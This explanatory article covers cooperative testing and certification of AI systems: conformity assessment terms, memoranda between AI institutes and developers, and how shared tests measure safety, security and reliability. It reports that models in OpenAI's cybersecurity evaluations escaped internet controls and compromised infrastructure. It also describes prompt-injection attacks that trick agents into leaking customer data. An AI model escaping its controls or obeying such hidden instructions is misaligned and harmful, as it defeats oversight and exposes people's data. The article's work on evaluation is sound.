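# Cooperative testing and certification of AI systems for safety, security and reliability

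## What testing, auditing and certifying an AI system mean, and who does each

Cooperative testing of artificial intelligence (AI) means that several organisations evaluate the same AI models or systems under an agreed plan, or share the methods and results of evaluations that each runs alone. The participants include companies that build AI, industry associations, standards bodies, government institutes and independent laboratories. They usually set out the arrangement in a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what they intend to do that normally has no legal force. They want to know whether a system is safe (it does no unacceptable harm), secure (it withstands attack) and reliable (it does its job consistently). Some also hope to issue certificates that customers or regulators could rely on.

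Most of these arrangements date from 2024 or later, but their vocabulary is much older and comes from the testing and certification of manufactured goods. The reference text for that vocabulary is *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). People often confuse "tested", "audited" and "certified" when they discuss AI, and the differences are easier to see in a more familiar product.

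### How a coffee maker gets its certificate

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for safety at work, requires approval for most electrical equipment in workplaces, such as an electric coffee maker in an office kitchen. OSHA's *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010) describes how a product gets approved.

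Standards organisations, not OSHA, write the safety requirements for coffee makers, but OSHA decides which laboratories may test against them. It reviews a laboratory's procedures and quality controls, recognises it for a specific list of test standards, and keeps checking it afterwards. The laboratory tests a sample of the coffee maker and, if the sample passes, inspects the factory to make sure that the machines produced there will match it. Only then does the laboratory issue a certificate and allow the manufacturer to put the laboratory's mark on every unit. Its inspectors return from time to time to confirm that the factory is still making the same machine. If somebody modifies a coffee maker in a way that changes its design, the approval for that machine is void.

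Testing means determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure, and it yields measurements. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that a test does not include any statement that the product meets its requirements. Someone has to review the evidence, decide whether the product meets the requirements, and put the decision in writing. When an independent body does this, the written statement is a certification. The whole process is called conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC define as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled".

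An audit gathers evidence, as a test does, but has a wider scope. The auditor collects records and other information and judges how far they satisfy requirements written before the audit began. At the coffee-maker factory, an auditor might read the complaint log and the procedure for rejecting faulty heating elements without switching on a machine.

Accreditation is a formal finding that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial for a stated range of work. It applies to the organisation, not to the products it tests or certifies. OSHA's recognition of laboratories serves much the same purpose, and OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* warn that recognising a laboratory does not endorse the equipment it certifies.

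Two limits of the coffee maker's certificate also apply to AI. First, a certificate can be no better than the standard behind it. Carnahan and Phelps describe a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element. A pot could meet this standard and still be dangerous. Second, a certificate may not be accepted everywhere. A coffee maker that bears only the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets European Union requirements, does not satisfy OSHA. Electrical manufacturers have partly solved this problem through mutual recognition, in which certifiers in different countries accept each other's work instead of repeating it. IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* describes the scheme they use.

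### Where AI evaluation stops short

People who test AI usually call their tests evaluations. An evaluation measures what a model or system can do or tends to do. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, extensively uses "capture the flag" challenges. The evaluators hide a piece of information, the flag, in a target computer system and ask an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with software tools) to find it. Software scores the attempt. After enough challenges, the evaluators have some idea of how well the agent can break into computers.

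That result is a measurement, like the readings from the coffee maker's bench test. It becomes part of a conformity assessment only if somebody has stated a requirement to hold it against, for instance that a developer may not release an agent that solves more than a certain share of the challenges without extra safeguards. For the most capable models such requirements are scarce. In AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, the institute reported that it had begun to define thresholds of this kind. It also judged the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. The position had not changed much by September 2025, when the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found technical standards for AI still in development and, as a result, no clarity about which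 standards AI systems, or the firms that check them, ought to meet. ("Assurance" is the British government's umbrella term for measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy.)

So AI has a great deal of testing and some auditing, while certification and accreditation are only starting.

### First, second and third parties

IECEE's *Taking conformity assessment further* (2019) describes the usual division of assessments by who carries them out. In first-party assessment the manufacturer evaluates its own product, in second-party assessment the buyer evaluates it, and in third-party assessment someone independent of both does.

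Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant's work still counts as first-party if the consultant acts on behalf of the company that hired them and under its control. An AI developer that brings in external experts to attack its model before release, and directs what they do, has therefore carried out a first-party assessment. The laboratory that tests the coffee maker also works for the manufacturer as a client, but the manufacturer does not control it.

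Government testers are harder to classify because they can be second or third parties. ISO/IEC count regulators who protect consumers among the bodies that represent the *user's* interest, which makes their assessments second-party. A ministry that tests a chatbot before buying it is also a second party. The AI Security Institute describes its work as third-party evaluation, which is reasonable so long as it neither buys nor regulates the models it tests.

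A manufacturer's written statement vouching for its own product is called a declaration, and only a third party can issue a certification. Carnahan and Phelps say that declarations generally suit cases where a faulty product would do little harm, where penalties deter cheating, or where someone can pull bad products off the market. The most capable AI models fit that description poorly. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

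### Model, system and organisation

Suppose a bank offers its customers an AI assistant. The assistant runs on a *model*, a trained network that takes in text and produces text, which the bank probably bought from a large developer. The bank has turned the model into a *system* by adding instructions, a filter against abusive requests, and a connection that lets the assistant look up account balances. The bank itself is an *organisation*, whose staff decide what the assistant may do and are told when something goes wrong. An assessor can examine any of the three, but a finding about one does not transfer to the others.

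A system can be safer than its model, because filters stop some requests before the model answers them. For that reason, the AI Security Institute sometimes deliberately breaks a developer's safeguards to see what the underlying model can do, and in other tests measures how strong the safeguards are. A system can also be more dangerous than its model. The institute lists web search, links to other software and additional training for a particular field among the changes after release that may call for new tests. A coffee maker similarly loses its approval when it is modified, but AI developers modify their products all the time.

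Auditors assess an organisation by comparing its written policies and procedures with a standard and then checking each year that staff follow them. Carnahan and Phelps call this management system certification. ISO/IEC 42001 is one such standard for AI, and UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, was assessing certifiers for it in 2025. A certificate is evidence that a company manages its AI in an orderly way, but it does not measure what any particular model does, so a certified company could still release a model that fails a safety test.

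### The partners

The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) in June 2025 and, by November 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. These two are the best-known government testers, but others also test AI systems.

| Kind of partner | Examples | Who they are |
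|---|---|---|
| Developers and their associations | Frontier Model Forum | A non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable models |
| Benchmark consortia | MLCommons | Companies and academics who publish shared tests, at first for the speed of AI hardware and later also for safety |
| Formal standards bodies | ISO and IEC; CEN and CENELEC; IEEE | The worldwide bodies; their European counterparts; and an engineers' professional association that also writes standards |
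| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute; US CAISI; Singapore AI Safety Institute | State or state-backed bodies that evaluate advanced AI |
| Government-linked foundations | AI Verify Foundation | A non-profit that a Singapore government agency set up in 2023 to develop open-source testing tools |
| Independent and commercial testers | BSI; BABL AI; METR | A national standards body that also sells AI testing; an auditing firm; a non-profit research group that evaluates frontier models |

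Several of the government institutes also work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

Some bodies fit more than one category. BSI, the British Standards Institution, helps to write standards and also sells a service that checks clients' algorithms, models and datasets using an ISO and IEC standard on bias. US CAISI both runs tests and writes guidance, and is part of NIST, which mainly works on measurement and standards. NIST says it is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about evaluating "uplift", the improvement in what people can do when AI helps them.

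### Why they need one another

Developers know their models best. They can test at any stage of training, with the safeguards off, and can check the training data when a result puzzles them. But they also benefit from good results. This conflict of interest starts when they design an evaluation, because they choose which risks to look for. The AI Security Institute considers independence in that choice one of the main things an outside evaluator contributes.

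Governments bring legal authority and access to sensitive information. Detailed work on how someone might misuse an AI model often requires sensitive information about the people who would try, and state testers are better placed to get it. A legislature can compel a company to submit to tests, but a testing institute may have no such power. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the institute's renaming in June 2025, US CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. It leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence department and the intelligence agencies. The same statement also charges it with guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation, so a government tester can have a stake in the result too.

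Capacity also limits how much testing government institutes can do. US CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In early November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on how AI systems performed. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that the centre might soften its findings to please the industry. Even a well-funded institute has to limit how much it tests. The British institute estimates that a quick automated check takes a week or two, and that an assessment with full teams of experts can take several weeks for a single system.

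Standards bodies offer a formal procedure. Their documents go through national committees and public consultation, and once CEN and CENELEC adopt a text, their national members in more than thirty countries must adopt it too and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. This takes time. The second edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary came sixteen years after the first. A gap that long does little harm to a list of definitions, but it would make a test for AI agents useless. There is still a decent argument for going slowly. The UK government warns that certifying methods while experts disagree about them would suggest a consensus that does not exist.

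Independent testers are free of most of these constraints but often lack access to the systems they are supposed to test. Britain had more than 524 companies in the AI assurance market in 2024, though firms that assess other people's systems made up a fairly small part of it. These firms told the government that they lacked information about the systems they were checking. Some clients worry about trade secrets or would rather focus on selling the product. Others don't know what an assessor needs and fear that sharing too much will put their own security at risk. Cooperation eases this problem, but a tester who depends on a developer's goodwill for access has a reason not to annoy the developer.

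Partners' results would be hard to compare even if every partner had all the access and staff it wanted. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports that ISO, NIST, IEEE and other bodies use only partly overlapping vocabularies, and that laboratories running deeper safety evaluations rarely use compatible protocols. It describes an initiative to make a test run in Nairobi carry the same weight in New York. The electrical trade has something close to this for coffee makers. In AI, a laboratory that doubts another's result generally has to repeat the test, which requires access to the model.

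Some partnerships divide the work along these lines. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the professional body BCS leads on qualifications for assessors in the British AI assurance consortium. The National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute handle measurement and innovation, and techUK, a trade association, leads the group that advises on behalf of industry.

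## What a memorandum of understanding can establish

Partners who divide up testing work have to write down who will do what. They could make these commitments legally binding by signing a contract or, if they are governments, a treaty. In AI testing they have mostly signed memoranda of understanding instead. Some of these led to tests within months, while others contain so little that nobody could tell whether the partners had kept them.

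### Why partners sign something that binds nobody

Governments like memoranda because they are quick to conclude. *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice*, a submission to the International Law Commission (the United Nations body that drafts and clarifies international law), lists flexibility as a principal benefit. A US agency can sign a memorandum without asking Congress. Australia also keeps memoranda out of its treaty-making process. Under the Australian foreign ministry's guidance note, *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, the agency that wants the memorandum drafts it, and the ministry's treaty lawyers check it for language that sounds binding.

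AI testing gives partners two more reasons to choose a memorandum over a binding contract. An institute such as US CAISI, which works through voluntary agreements, can get only what developers are willing to give, and a company's lawyers will probably approve a statement of intent more readily than a duty with penalties. Models also change faster than lawyers can redraft contracts, so a contract that listed the models and tests of early 2024 would have been of little use by 2026.

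In June 2026 a committee of the International Law Commission adopted a working definition of international agreements that are not legally binding. According to *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026), it covers written agreements between states or international organisations that do not in themselves create rights or obligations "under international law". The committee added "under international law" because such an agreement may still have binding effects under a country's own law. The definition includes agreements between ministries or government agencies, such as a memorandum between the American and British institutes, but not agreements involving private bodies, such as one between a government and OpenAI or between two non-profits.

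National law determines whether a memorandum of understanding between two organisations is legally binding. Under English law, a memorandum creates no legal obligation unless the text expressly provides for one, according to the University of Cambridge's staff guidance note, *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)*. The university wants English law to govern its memoranda because other legal systems may differ. A developer in California and a research institute in Warsaw would also benefit from agreeing on which law governs their memorandum.

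British officials use "memorandum of understanding" for non-binding texts, but some states also use it for binding ones, according to Council of Europe material on British practice. Drafters therefore choose vocabulary that shows whether a text is meant to bind. A memorandum has Participants who "decide" that they "will" do something, whereas a treaty has Parties who "agree" that they "shall" do it. A memorandum also "comes into effect" rather than "enters into force". Australia's model memorandum also requires the partners to resolve any dispute by talking to each other and bars them from taking it to a court or any other third party.

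"Agreement" is the word most likely to mislead. The American government reserves it for binding documents between states and asked the International Law Commission to stop using it for anything else, though the committee kept it. Press releases about AI use the word much more loosely. NIST calls its memoranda with American AI developers "agreements", but *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding.

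### What needs a separate contract

A partner that wants an enforceable right has to get it from a document other than the memorandum. The American submission gives two examples that matter for testing: who owns the intellectual property the partners create, and who must pay the costs. Suppose two institutes write a thousand test questions together, and one wants to keep them secret so that developers cannot train on them, while the other wants to give them to a standards body. A memorandum can record what they hope to do, but neither could hold the other to it. The submission also gives the example of staff exchanges, where only a binding text can grant visiting officials legal immunity in the host country.

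Confidentiality usually needs a binding text too, because a developer that lends out an unreleased model will want a legal remedy if the details leak. The partners can sign a separate non-disclosure agreement or make only the memorandum's confidentiality clause binding. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, similarly requires a separate data-sharing agreement before the two sides process any personal data between them.

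A non-binding memorandum of understanding cannot determine who pays for damage caused during testing. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in its own cybersecurity evaluations the month before had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They had compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (EconoTimes, *Poland’s NASK and OpenAI Sign Pact to Explore AI Safety Research*, 2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests. If a partner laboratory had been running them, the general law on negligence might have determined who had to pay for the damage.

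According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *International Commitments Primer*, formal agreements on scientific cooperation typically set out how scientists visit each other, how the partners transfer equipment and samples, and on what terms they exchange information. The signatories of an informal document may, but need not, announce that they intend to negotiate a formal one later.

### Promises to test and promises to explore

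Outsiders can check whether the American and British institutes fulfilled one clause of their first memorandum, from April 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the institutes intended to perform at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Using a public model made this easy to do, since neither institute needed a developer's permission.

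That November the two institutes and Singapore's led a pilot test of a general-purpose model, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They ran it for the Network and with a third partner, so it matches the clause reasonably well but not exactly. The American and British institutes also intended to pool expertise "by exploring personnel exchanges". A single conversation about exchanges would satisfy that clause, even if no staff were ever exchanged.

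"Exploring" appears again in the partnership between Britain and Canada, which dates from May 2024 and which the two governments renewed on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists three priorities:

- security standards that are compatible enough for each country to recognise good practice in the other;
- more sharing of information, with sensitive reports going through the channels of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand);
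- regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them.

The Five Eyes channel is the most concrete of these because it already exists. The governments will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, almost two and a half years after they first became partners.

A memorandum can also link two parts of one government, as when the US Departments of Commerce and Energy signed one in 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department and DOE Sign Memorandum of Understanding*, NIST and its AI safety institute could lend staff expertise to the Energy Department and its national laboratories. The partners would also develop classified evaluations of the chemical and biological risks of advanced models, and work on technologies that protect personal and commercially sensitive data. These tasks are more specific than most, but the public can do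 little to check work on classified evaluations.

OpenAI has signed several memoranda with governments and their institutes, and their wording is mostly cautious. The section on technical information in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) states that the two sides *will* collaborate to understand and reduce security risks. But it says only that this "may include" a new information-sharing programme with the AI Security Institute, joint safety research and the development of safeguards, so OpenAI could do none of these and still comply with the text.

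OpenAI and Japan AISI signed a memorandum in May 2026 in which they agreed to exchange views on evaluation methods and explore the scope for cooperation, according to Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026). The institute had signed a similar document with Anthropic seven months earlier. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) summarizes that document as an exchange of information and good practice on how companies can evaluate their models.

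South Korea's AI Safety Institute signed a more distinctive memorandum with OpenAI in June 2026. MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026) reports that the two will exchange technical information to develop evaluations that reflect the Korean language and local society. An American developer would struggle to do that well alone, so both sides have a reason to take part. According to Digital Today, the memorandum extends an earlier one between OpenAI and the South Korean science ministry to cover safety. The ministry signed with Anthropic in the same week, and Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* (2026) reports that their agreement covers evaluations of autonomous agents as well as models.

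OpenAI's newest memorandum is with NASK, a Polish national research institute that houses the country's AI safety institute. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI announced that the two had signed an agreement "to explore collaboration" on safety, security and technical research. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had not given a budget, schedule, first projects or evaluation protocols, or named any models for NASK to assess. CERT Polska, the cybersecurity team within NASK, had already used OpenAI's models to find six flaws in the software of a widely used make of network router. Two of the flaws together could let an attacker take full control of a device.

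The announcement of a memorandum can use firmer language than the memorandum itself. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "commitment" to work with Australia's AI Safety Institute as central to its new memorandum with the Australian government. Ayres, the Australian minister, wrote of Anthropic's "intent" to work with the institute. The memorandum, which the Australian Government (2026) published the next day, states the partners' "shared understanding and intent". In May, Australia signed a memorandum with Britain to deepen cooperation between the two countries' institutes. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

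Bodies outside government sign memoranda too. On 29 May 2024 the benchmark consortium MLCommons and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation signed a "memorandum of intent". According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Collaboration with MLCommons*, they planned a common set of benchmarks, tools and testing approaches for generative AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring them. MLCommons wanted the result to become a baseline that developers and buyers accept worldwide. In November 2024 a consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies, brought together by South Korea's new AI safety institute, signed a memorandum on policy research, evaluation and development, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*.

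Work under that memorandum produced a usable safety benchmark, AILuminate, which MLCommons (2024) designed with the foundation's help and released in December 2024. AIwire reports that a version with French followed in 2025. MLCommons had already begun work on a safety benchmark when it signed, so the memorandum probably sped up or widened the project rather than starting it.

### Clauses on access

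Few of these memoranda give testers access to systems to test. The clearest exceptions are the American institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published in August 2024, says that each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

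This led to at least one repair. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, US CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. An attack using these flaws bypassed the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

In May 2026 US CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

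NIST also disclosed that the partners had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Developers still gave the government access, but the purpose had changed with the administration. In 2024 NIST had presented the work as research on AI safety. In 2026 it put national security first, and listed among the benefits giving the government a clear view of "the state of international AI competition".

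Google DeepMind's memorandum with DSIT gives the AI Security Institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". This wording is firmer than "may include" because it names who gets access and to what. It does not specify how long before release the access begins, whether the models' safeguards are on, or over whom the institute has priority. The institute and the company also signed a memorandum on research. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, it provides for shared data and joint publications, at first on monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and on the effects of AI on the economy.

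### Clauses on money, publication and time

Governments tend to be explicit about money, even when none is committed. DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind creates no financial commitments. It also addresses an obvious conflict of interest, since Google hopes to sell AI services to the British government and the memorandum mentions a possible "Gemini for Government" offer. The partners added that taking part would neither help nor harm the company in any future competition for contracts. The clause is sensible, though an outsider could hardly tell whether a civil servant had been influenced.

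Clauses on publishing test results are scarcer. DSIT's memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind have none. Subject to exceptions, American law requires the government to publish the text of non-binding memoranda with foreign partners if they could reasonably be expected to affect US foreign policy significantly, or if designated members of Congress ask about them. This requirement presumably would not apply to a memorandum between NIST and an American developer. NIST announced both sets of its agreements in press releases that did not include the texts.

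For duration, the memorandum with Google DeepMind lasts 36 months. DSIT's memorandum with OpenAI has no end date, no review and no exit clause. The fullest terms on timing are in a later US–UK memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the two governments signed on 18 September 2025. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, they intended to:

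- have US CAISI and the AI Security Institute work towards best practice in measuring AI models, and exchange staff;
- set up a ministerial working group within six months of the memorandum becoming operative;
- review progress within twelve months and every year after that;
- give 180 days' notice before leaving, unless they settled on another date together.

Three months later the United States suspended it. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reports that American officials were frustrated with British rules on food and industrial goods, which are unrelated to AI testing. The 180 days did not prevent the suspension, because the same section of the memorandum made the whole deal operative only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade deal. Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) reports that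 a US official cited that section. The British government said on 17 December 2025 that it was focused on resuming talks.

The two institutes' work was part of a deal that also covered nuclear power, quantum computing and 6G networks, which exposed it to a dispute over food. A narrow memorandum between the institutes alone would have been less attractive as leverage. They already had one, from 2024, and the governments had written into the new deal that it was not intended to affect existing agreements, so on paper the suspension left the 2024 memorandum in place.

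### The agreements compared

In the table, "announcement" means that the terms come from a partner's description and not from the signed document.

| Partners and date | Stated tasks | Access to models | Money, dates and publication | Known to have followed | Terms taken from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes, April 2024 | At least one joint test; explore staff exchanges | A public model for the joint test | Took effect at once; no deadline announced | Pilot test with Singapore, November 2024 | U.S. Department of Commerce, announcement |
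| US Commerce and Energy departments, 2024 | Classified chemical and biological evaluations; privacy technology | None announced | None announced | None known | U.S. Department of Commerce, announcement |
| MLCommons and AI Verify Foundation, May 2024 | Common benchmarks and tools | None reported | None reported | AILuminate, December 2024; French version, 2025 | AI Verify Foundation, announcement |
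| US institute with OpenAI and with Anthropic, August 2024 | Research, testing, feedback on safety | Major new models, before and after release | None announced | Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent fixed; terms renegotiated by May 2026 | NIST, announcement |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | "May include" information sharing and research | None | None | None known | DSIT, full text |
| US and UK governments, September 2025 | Best practice in measurement; staff exchange | None | No funds; yearly review; 180 days' notice | US suspension, December 2025 | White House, full text |
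| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Information exchange; joint research | "Priority" access to frontier models | No funds; 36 months; publication left to a research memorandum | Research memorandum, announced with it | DSIT, full text |
| US CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Evaluations and targeted research | Before and after release; classified testing possible | None announced | None known for these three alone | NIST, announcement |
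| Australia and UK, May 2026 | Share information; joint research; support the Network | None announced | None announced | None known | Australian Government, official overview |
| Japan's institute and OpenAI, May 2026 | Exchange views; explore cooperation | None announced | None announced | None known | Japan AISI, official summary |
| South Korea's institute and OpenAI, June 2026 | Benchmarks for high-risk uses; Korean-language evaluation | None reported | None reported | None known | MLex, summary of ministry statement |
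| UK and Canada, October 2026 | Standards; information sharing; explore coordinated evaluations | None announced | None announced | None known | Cabinet Office, announcement |
| OpenAI and NASK, October 2026 | Explore ways to assess models and find flaws | No models named | No budget or schedule announced | None known | EconoTimes, on OpenAI's announcement |

Several of these agreements are only months old, so a lack of results is not yet a sign of failure. Among the older ones, precise wording has not reliably predicted results. MLCommons and the AI Verify Foundation signed only a statement of intent, yet released a benchmark within about six months. The Technology Prosperity Deal had a timetable, but its implementation stopped before the first scheduled date. It seems to matter more whether the partners want the same product and already have people working on it.

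Partners do not always need a memorandum. In October 2026, about thirty researchers and engineers from the Japanese and South Korean institutes spent two days comparing their evaluation methods. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) notes that the Japanese institute's account mentions no signed document or plan for joint work.

Precise wording in a memorandum is still worthwhile because it lets outsiders see whether the partners did what they announced. This matters most when the results might embarrass one of the partners.

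### An illustration with three partners

The following memorandum is invented. An association of companies that sell AI customer-service agents, a national standards body and a government-funded laboratory want to know how easily an attacker can trick such agents into giving away customers' data. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, which the agent may obey when it reads the email. The companies hope for a result they can show buyers, and the standards body wants evidence for a standard it is drafting.

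| Clause | Weak wording | Checkable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The Participants will promote trustworthy AI. | The Participants will measure how often hidden instructions in an email cause an agent to disclose another customer's data. |
| Scope | The work will cover relevant AI systems. | The work will cover six named agents, in the versions on sale on 1 March. It will not cover the underlying models on their own. |
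| Roles | The Participants will contribute according to their strengths. | The Association will recruit the six companies by 1 April. The Standards Body will approve the test protocol by 1 May. The Laboratory will run every test and sign the report. |
| Access | Companies will provide appropriate access. | Each company will give the Laboratory a working account for 20 working days from 1 June, with all filters on, and will report any change to the agent in that time. |
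| Confidentiality | The Participants will respect sensitive information. | Before access begins, each company and the Laboratory will sign a binding non-disclosure agreement. It will list what is secret and for how long. Scores will not be on the list. |
| Conflicts of interest | The Participants will avoid conflicts of interest. | Everyone who designs, runs or scores a test will declare any payment from, or shares in, a member company over the past three years. Nobody will work on the test of a company in which they have an interest. |
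| Publication | The Participants may publish findings where appropriate. | The Laboratory will publish all six scores by 30 September. Companies will have 15 working days to point out errors but no veto. |
| Cost | The Participants will seek adequate resources. | The Association will pay the Laboratory €200,000 before testing starts, under a separate contract. The fee will not depend on the results. |
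| Review | The Participants will review progress regularly. | The Participants will meet on 15 November and publish a list of every task above, with the date on which they completed it. |
| Exit | Any Participant may withdraw at any time. | A Participant may withdraw on 30 days' written notice, which the others will publish. The Laboratory will still publish the results of completed tests. |

The checkable version is no more binding than the weak one. It uses "will" throughout, and if the laboratory missed the September deadline, nobody could take it to court over the memorandum, though everyone could see that it was late. The non-disclosure agreement and the fee contract are the enforceable parts. The partners would also need to settle in a binding text who owns the test emails, since the standards body will want to reuse them, and who pays if one of the emails reaches a live system and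 a real customer's data leaks.

The companies would probably object most to publishing the scores. A company that expects to come last of the six may refuse to join, and its absence would make the industry look better than it is. The partners could compromise by publishing the scores without the companies' names. This would give buyers less information, but an outsider could still check that six scores appeared by 30 September.

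The dates can become outdated. If a company replaces its agent in May, a laboratory that keeps to the schedule will spend June testing something that customers no longer use. The partners would then do better to amend the memorandum than to follow it. Australia's model text lets participants amend at any time by mutual written consent. The three partners could add a commitment to publish each amendment with the reason for it, so that they cannot quietly rewrite a missed deadline.

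## What a shared test must specify

In the invented memorandum, the standards body has until 1 May to approve a test protocol for six customer-service agents. The protocol has to specify everything that could change an agent's score, including the test emails, the agent's settings and the grading method. If it only told the laboratory to check that the agents were "secure", a second laboratory could do equally careful work and rank the six in a different order. Before partners can share a test of safety, security or reliability, they have to define that property as something a laboratory can count.

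### Safety

Most safety tests measure either how much harm a model could help someone do or how often it refuses to help.

To measure harmful capability, evaluators give a model problems from a dangerous field and count the right answers, so a higher score means more harmful capability. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with US CAISI. The benchmark should help government agencies assess a model's risk in chemical applications, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026).

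To measure refusal, evaluators send requests that the model should decline and count how many it declines. They also need similar-looking harmless requests that it should answer, such as a nurse asking how much paracetamol is dangerous, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

A model may be able to explain how to make a nerve agent but almost always refuse to do so. It would do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities and well on a test of refusals. Which result matters more depends on whether anyone can bypass the refusals. People who download a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing, so certification of a model with downloadable weights ought to be based on its capabilities. Refusals matter more for a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers.

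### Security

A security test needs a description of the attacker. NIST published a draft vocabulary for this in November 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. An attacker who can add false examples to a model's training data calls for a different test from one who can only send the model an email.

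The six agents face an attacker who sends emails. The laboratory could set up a mailbox for a fictional company and give each fictional customer a unique account number. It would then send each agent several hundred emails, some containing a hidden instruction to reveal another customer's number. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. A short program can search the agent's replies for the numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that extract one. The laboratory also has to count how many ordinary emails the agent answers properly, because an agent that never replied would have an attack success rate of zero.

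Agents can leak data without being attacked, for instance by confusing two customers with the same surname. The AI Verify Foundation lists data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts as separate risks in its guidance for companies joining its testing programme. The laboratory could measure accidental leaks by running the same search on replies to ordinary emails.

A low attack success rate can be misleading. If each malicious email has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting the data. The protocol therefore has to state how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the attacker can learn from failures. Testing with human attackers allows for such learning, while testing with a fixed list of emails does not. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes competitions to develop new attacks as a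 distinctive way to assess how secure AI systems are.

### Reliability

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p on each attempt, and one attempt does not affect the next. It fails all k attempts with probability (1−p)^k, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1−(1−p)^k. It succeeds every time with probability p^k. If p = 0.9 and k = 5, the agent has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once but a 59% chance of succeeding every time.

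Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits tasks where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, such as searching for a mathematical proof. It also suits testing whether a model could help a hacker, who may need only one success. A bank whose assistant moves customers' money needs the assistant to work every time, so it should ask for the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p.

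Average accuracy cannot replace either number. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their runs on a set of 100 tasks:

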